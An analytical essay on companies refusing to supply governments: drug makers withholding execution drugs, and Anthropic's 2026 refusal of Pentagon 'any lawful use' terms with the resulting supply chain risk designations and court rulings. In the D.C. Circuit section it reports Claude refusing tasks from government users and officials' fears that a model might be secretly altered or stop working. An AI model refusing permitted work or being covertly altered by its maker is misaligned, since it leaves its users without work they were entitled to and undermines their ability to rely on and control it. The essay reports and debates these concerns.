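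Texas is a useful comparison because it never had to stop executions for lack of drugs. TCADP's *Texas Death Penalty Facts* (2026) counts 604 executions there between 1982 and mid-November 2026. Texas carried out about 21 a year from 1996 to 2015 (71% of the total) and about seven a year in the past decade (12%). A shortage cannot explain a fall of two thirds in a state with a steady supply. Annual executions nationwide fell by 26 between 2010 and 2016, and Texas accounted for ten of that drop.

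Prosecutors and juries had become less willing to seek or impose death sentences. New sentences fell from more than 300 a year in the mid-1990s to 23 in 2025. This decline reduces executions only slowly, because the people executed in 2025 had spent an average of 27 years on death row. About 2,000 people are still there, so a shortage of prisoners does not explain the low number of executions either. In the short run, that number depends more on the courts and on how hard state officials push for executions.

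Florida shows how much officials matter. It too had drugs throughout, and its governor alone decides when to sign a death warrant. PBS's *Florida executes ex-police officer convicted of murder* reports that Governor Ron DeSantis oversaw nine executions in his first six years in office. Florida then executed 19 people in 2025 and 21 more by 3 December 2026. Robin Maher, who directs the Death Penalty Information Center, told Axios that the national rise in 2025 reflected both pressure from the Trump administration and state officials' willingness to go along with it. Outside Florida, states executed 28 people in 2025 and 19 in 2026 up to 3 December, so there has been no general recovery to attribute to a better supply of drugs.

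The refusals had their clearest effect in the states that paused:

| State | Pause linked to lack of drugs | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | More than a decade | Resumed after the 2023 secrecy law; seven executions by the end of 2025 |
| Louisiana | About 15 years | One execution, with nitrogen, in March 2025 |
| Ohio | Since 2018 | Eight executions scheduled for 2026, all postponed to 2029 |

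Even here, a shortage was rarely the only obstacle. Louisiana had a method that needed no drugs in 2025, but its officials carried out only one of the five death warrants they signed that year. In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine has blamed the pharmaceutical companies for his reprieves. He warned in 2019 that they might stop selling the state medicines for its patients if it used their products in executions. But Ohio's legislature could have adopted nitrogen or a firing squad, as other states did, and it has not. Shortages seem to have lasted longest where officials were least determined to get around them.

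Ohio's pause gives a rough upper limit on how many executions the refusals delayed there. The state carried out 56 executions between 1999 and 2018, or nearly three a year. At that rate, it would have executed about two dozen more people since. If we include the smaller states that paused, the refusals may have delayed a few dozen executions across the country. This is a guess, because nobody knows how many of those prisoners would have won a stay or a reprieve anyway.

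A delayed execution may still take place, as several did in South Carolina. But the delay is still valuable to a prisoner. Research by Frank Baumgartner of the University of North Carolina and the Death Penalty Information Center found that the most likely outcome of a death sentence is that a court overturns it and the prisoner receives a lesser one. Each extra year gives lawyers more time to achieve that and voters more time to change the law.

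### Whether the refusals made executions worse

An editorial carried by Death Penalty News (2026) opposes the death penalty but blames the campaign against selling execution drugs for some of the suffering of prisoners. It argues that after companies stopped selling the drugs, states turned to "less reliable workarounds that led to gruesome scenes in execution chambers". Even Maya Foa of Reprieve warned in 2016 that secret compounding could lead to more botched executions.

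The refusals also made some prisoners' lawsuits harder to win. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the US Supreme Court allowed Oklahoma to use midazolam and held that prisoners who challenge an execution method must identify an available alternative that would cause much less pain. The prisoners proposed two better drugs, thiopental and pentobarbital, but Oklahoma could not get either, partly because the makers had refused to supply them for executions.

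The objection is strongest for 2010 to 2014, when states used old imported thiopental and began experimenting with midazolam. It explains failed executions in general less well. The political scientist Austin Sarat classified about 7% of lethal injections up to 2010 as botched, almost all of them with drugs that states had obtained before the refusals took effect. Many recent failures also happened before any drug reached the prisoner, so a purer drug would not have prevented them. In May 2026, Tennessee staff punctured Tony Carruthers at least a dozen times and then gave up because they could not find a usable vein.

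A shortage of execution drugs does not force a state to use a bad substitute. Officials can postpone an execution, as Ohio's governor has done, and they are responsible for what they choose instead. This is a better answer to the charge that the company is to blame for a cruel substitute than to the charge that its refusal leads to more suffering. A company that can predict a cruel substitute should still weigh the extra suffering against the executions it expects to delay. A manufacturer that objects to capital punishment itself may accept that suffering, while one that objects mainly to painful deaths has more reason to hesitate before refusing.

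### The failed execution of Christa Pike

Tennessee tried to execute Christa Pike on 30 September 2026 for a murder she committed in 1995, at 18. According to her lawyers' *Emergency Motion to Preserve Relevant Evidence* (2026), staff used at least seven needles to try to reach a vein and gave her two lethal doses of pentobarbital. During the procedure, she said her arm felt "like it's about to burst open". She reached hospital with both arms swollen, burned and blistered, and spent days on a ventilator. *Tennessee Reviews Lethal Injection Process After Botched Execution* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Pike is the first person in the modern era of the American death penalty to receive lethal injection drugs and survive.

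Pike had sued nine months earlier, warning that her small veins would make the drug hard to deliver and that a leak could injure her without killing her quickly. Her lawyers now think most of the pentobarbital pooled in her arms instead of entering her bloodstream. If they are right, this was another failure to place a needle and had little to do with the manufacturers' refusals.

But nobody has shown that the drug itself was sound. Pike's lawyers want to know whether it had expired and whether someone had mixed, transported or stored it badly. "We still don't know exactly what happened that night," one of them, Luke Ihnen, told the Associated Press. The governor has ordered an independent review and postponed the state's next execution.

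In October, Judge I'Ashea Myles ordered the state to preserve the evidence and let Pike's lawyers inspect and test any leftover pentobarbital. On 6 November the state asked her to withdraw their right to examine the drug, because the vials could reveal the supplier. WRGA's *Tennessee warns executions could grind to a halt* (2026) quotes an affidavit from the unnamed employee who buys the drug. The employee said the supplier had "made it clear" that it would stop selling to the state if identified, and thought Tennessee was unlikely to find another. Suppliers had told the employee they feared threats, harassment and boycotts. Myles had not ruled on the request by 10 November.

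The state has an interest in making its supply sound fragile, and outsiders cannot question an anonymous employee. But the claim fits Tennessee's loss of its earlier supplier in 2024. If the claim is true, the secrecy law is what keeps public disapproval from stopping the sales.

Pike's lawyers say naming the supplier "has never been the goal". The judge could perhaps have a neutral laboratory test the drug and report its strength, purity and age without naming the supplier. The state says someone could identify the supplier even from a redacted label, but that is a weaker reason to withhold the vials from an independent chemist than from Pike's own team.

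Losing the supplier might not end executions in Tennessee. Marsha Blackburn, who takes over as governor in January, has called for the state to explore other methods, including the electric chair.

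## When the refused buyer punishes the supplier

A prison department has little power to hurt a company that refuses to sell it a drug, but a national government can do a supplier a lot of harm. After Anthropic refused its terms, the Pentagon turned in 2026 to suppliers that accepted them and tried to cut Anthropic off from the rest of the defence industry. Anthropic sued in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

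### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. The fullest account of what followed is the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance. When the Pentagon signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic until March 2026.

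The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's internal AI portal. The Pentagon wanted every restriction removed. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to all the Pentagon's AI suppliers in his "any lawful use" directive, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

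The private emails stayed polite while both sides argued in public. Amodei wrote on 15 January that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he respected the military's expertise in running its own operations. He also published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

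The military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael, the official leading the talks, later wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

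On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

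Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

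The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. They made two designations, each under a different law. That same morning, Michael sent Amodei the email about being "very close" to a deal.

### The government's tools

The buyer's mildest response to a refusal is to end the contract. Federal contracts generally let the government do this whenever it likes, as long as it pays for work already done. The supplier then loses only L, the profit on the refused business.

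A supply chain risk designation goes further than cancelling a contract because it also affects the government's other suppliers. If a contractor has built Claude into an intelligence system, a designation can force the contractor to remove it, which cancelling Anthropic's own contract would not do. The first of the two laws, section 3252 of the military code, covers national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command and weapons. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, it grew out of a breach in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of information technology. Under both laws, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

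A section 3252 designation leaves a contractor free to use the product elsewhere. According to Mondaq, the Justice Department's lawyers conceded in the California case that contractors could use Claude for commercial customers and for other federal agencies. Under a general licence, they could even use it to write software that would go into a national security system. The Pentagon would need some other way to forbid that.

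Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went much further than this. He said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude for payroll and stop the big cloud companies, which also serve the Pentagon, from selling Anthropic computing power. Just Security, another legal site, objected at the time that this far exceeded his statutory authority. The California court agreed, calling it a secondary boycott.

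The Defense Production Act of 1950 could override a refusal, whereas the other tools only penalize it. The act lets the president require a company to accept government orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders.

Hegseth never issued such an order, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Commerce Department rules generally let a company turn down a priority order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or the company does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms and that it had no unrestricted model to sell. But the department can direct otherwise, and it is unclear whether the government could use the law to make a company train a new model. The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), pointed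 out that the government was calling Anthropic a risk while threatening to compel it to supply its technology.

### What it cost Anthropic

Civilian agencies obeyed the president within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped or suspended Claude, and the nuclear weapons agency sent Anthropic stop-work orders. TechRadar reported that the health department told its staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. Section 3252 gives the head of the Pentagon no power over these agencies, so the president's order harmed Anthropic in a way that a designation could not.

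Anthropic told the California court that more than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. If all the measures stayed in force, Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It thought its total revenue for 2026 could fall by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement.

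The company made that forecast when it needed to prove serious harm, and the full measures lasted only a month. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the California court issued a preliminary injunction suspending the president's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the 2018 act, gave the losses less weight. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

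Anthropic's own reassurances weakened its case. The judges quoted Amodei telling customers that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of them. They also cited his message to staff that the public saw the company "as the heroes", and a press report that the refusal was bringing in downloads and business deals, according to an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog. A company in this position has to calm its customers, but it should expect the government to cite its reassurances as evidence that the punishment did little harm.

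### Two courts and two laws

The two courts ruled within a month of each other.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
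| Hearing for the company | Required before the designation | Could come afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on a four-page memo by Michael, the only explanation the government gave for its actions. Michael wrote that the risk became unacceptable partly because Anthropic used the negotiations for its "own public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

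The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in force for two years without worrying anyone at the Pentagon. The government's lawyers had also said they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model, regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the real fear, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed it.

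She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, and that the government should have heard the company before acting. The government admitted procedural errors, and its records did not show what milder measures it had considered. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his authority.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk exists if "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Katsas gave the key words their dictionary meanings. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that "manipulate" then means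 only to operate or control skilfully, and "deny" means to decline to allow.

On that reading, Anthropic posed a risk because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its motives for doing so were irrelevant. The majority noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and that the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority thought this was not enough, because the Pentagon would need new versions.

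The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's response and refused on 3 June to change its decision, so Anthropic could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. On milder measures, the majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

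Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 act did not cover Anthropic at all. She read "manipulate" in the company of "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive acts of subversion. A supplier that openly enforces the limits in its contract does nothing of the kind. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking designation as a security threat. (The Clearinghouse's summary reports that she placed Anthropic within the definition, which is the reverse of what she argued.)

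Each reading has some support in the text. The older law referred to an adversary, but in 2018 Congress wrote "any person", which suggests it wanted a broader rule. But if "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, the words before it add very little, and almost every software company that enforces a licence poses a risk. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's statements about the threats it had in mind support a narrower reading.

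The majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into the model. By that reasoning, a company that builds its refusal into the product gives the government better grounds for designating it than one that only asks the customer for a promise. Relying on a promise may not be safe either, because the majority also cited the uncertainty caused by the dispute over what the contract allowed.

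Katsas and Lin disagreed most sharply about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument from timing. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and talks continued after Amodei's January 2026 essay. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the clause, so the majority concluded that it acted because of the refusal. Henderson did not reach this question, because her reading of the statute had already decided the case.

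The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon acted because of Amodei's refusal or his public criticism, since both came in the same statement. Hegseth had tied his ultimatum to the contract term two days earlier, which is good evidence for the majority's view. But Michael's memo listed the publicity among his reasons, and that is good evidence for Lin's. The Pentagon may well have acted for both reasons. If so, the result depends partly on who has to prove what, and Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the criticism.

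Free speech law therefore gives a refusing company a reason to speak publicly. Lin protected Anthropic's public criticism, and a company that refuses quietly would find it harder to bring the same claim. But that criticism also seems to be what angered the buyer. A company can at least keep its private messages courteous and offer to help the customer move to another supplier. Anthropic did both, and Lin cited both in concluding that officials who accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military were really objecting to its public criticism.

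The rulings do not formally conflict, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But one valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Lin's ruling still matters for everything else, including Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Whatever the court decides,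 the losing side can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own moral limits, the armed forces would have to follow a patchwork of private rules, which each company could rewrite after a change of owner or opinion. Officers planning an operation need to know beforehand that their tools will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, criticised Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". (AFPI is the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and Thayer filed a brief on the government's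 side in Washington.)

This argument holds even if the Pentagon never wanted to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman said in February 2026 that it had no interest in either use. The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which uses were allowed. It could reasonably worry about promising to avoid even a use it didn't want, because "mass surveillance" is a vague term and a supplier might later interpret it more broadly than the Pentagon did.

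Amodei accepted part of the Pentagon's argument, writing in his statement of 26 February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". His side argues that declining to sell for a purpose is different from deciding what the military may do. Anthropic's two restrictions left the Pentagon free to do the same things with another company's model or one of its own. Companies and their customers routinely negotiate limits on the use of software, and a customer that dislikes the limits can buy from another supplier.

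Anthropic's defenders can also question how democratic the Pentagon's position was. The "any lawful use" requirement came from one cabinet member's directive, and Congress never voted on it. Elected officials need to hear from people who understand the technology, and punishment discourages them from speaking. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of AI.

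The supplier's argument is weakest when the government cannot buy elsewhere. If only one company could supply something the country needed, or if every company refused the same use, their private decisions would amount to national policy. That was not the case in February 2026, when Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. In a real emergency, an order under the Defense Production Act would at least address the problem openly, although Congress would still have to decide the limits of such orders.

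Both sides agree that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. Thayer wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch vendors before any punishment began. Lin said that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her injunction did not require it to use Claude. Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige the Pentagon to continue a contract it considered dangerous.

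Everything the government did beyond that remains in dispute. The Pentagon could have let the agreement end and told its contractors, through ordinary contract terms, not to deliver anything that depended on Claude. The designations added speed, a damaging label and fear among customers with no connection to the military. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the result was effectively debarment, a formal ban on a contractor, without the required procedure.

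Such measures are justified if the government has good reason to fear sabotage, but it had little evidence for that fear. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so its only remaining reason to single out Claude was distrust of the company. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is weak evidence either way, because engineers have to replace each connected system separately. The Pentagon's later dealings with Anthropic are harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

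### What Anthropic kept, and whether others could do the same

By early December 2026, nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic still had both restrictions in place. It had lost its agreement with the Pentagon, and its rivals had taken the work on broader terms. The surviving designation kept Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

The government continued some of its dealings with Anthropic. In April the company announced a new model, Mythos, and offered it to selected users for finding weaknesses in software. Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials on 17 April. Lin cites news reports from around the same time indicating that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A supplier with an unusually good product can apparently keep some business with a government that is trying to punish it,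 but most companies that refuse will not have such a product.

The next company to refuse may have to defy a standard rule rather than a single negotiator. Hegseth's January directive gave the department 180 days to put the "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, proposed a similar clause that would have required AI suppliers to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". A small supplier cannot bargain over standard terms, so it would have to accept such a clause or give up federal work.

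A law banning the harmful uses could make the supplier's restrictions unnecessary. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation. Under such a law, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude both. The law would also meet the Pentagon's objection to suppliers setting the limits, since elected officials would have set them, and it would apply whichever supplier's model the Pentagon used.

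A legislature can also act against a refusal. Citigroup lost most of its municipal bond business in Texas because of a state law, before dropping its 2018 gun policy in 2025. The law set a condition for public contracts in advance and required companies to certify that they met it, so Texas did not need to accuse Citigroup of endangering anyone.

Anthropic could attack the Pentagon's findings in court because officials had to support their specific claims about the company with evidence. Citigroup had much less to challenge. The Texas penalty was also milder, since the bank lost only one line of business in one state, but it would have lasted as long as both the bank's policy and the law remained.
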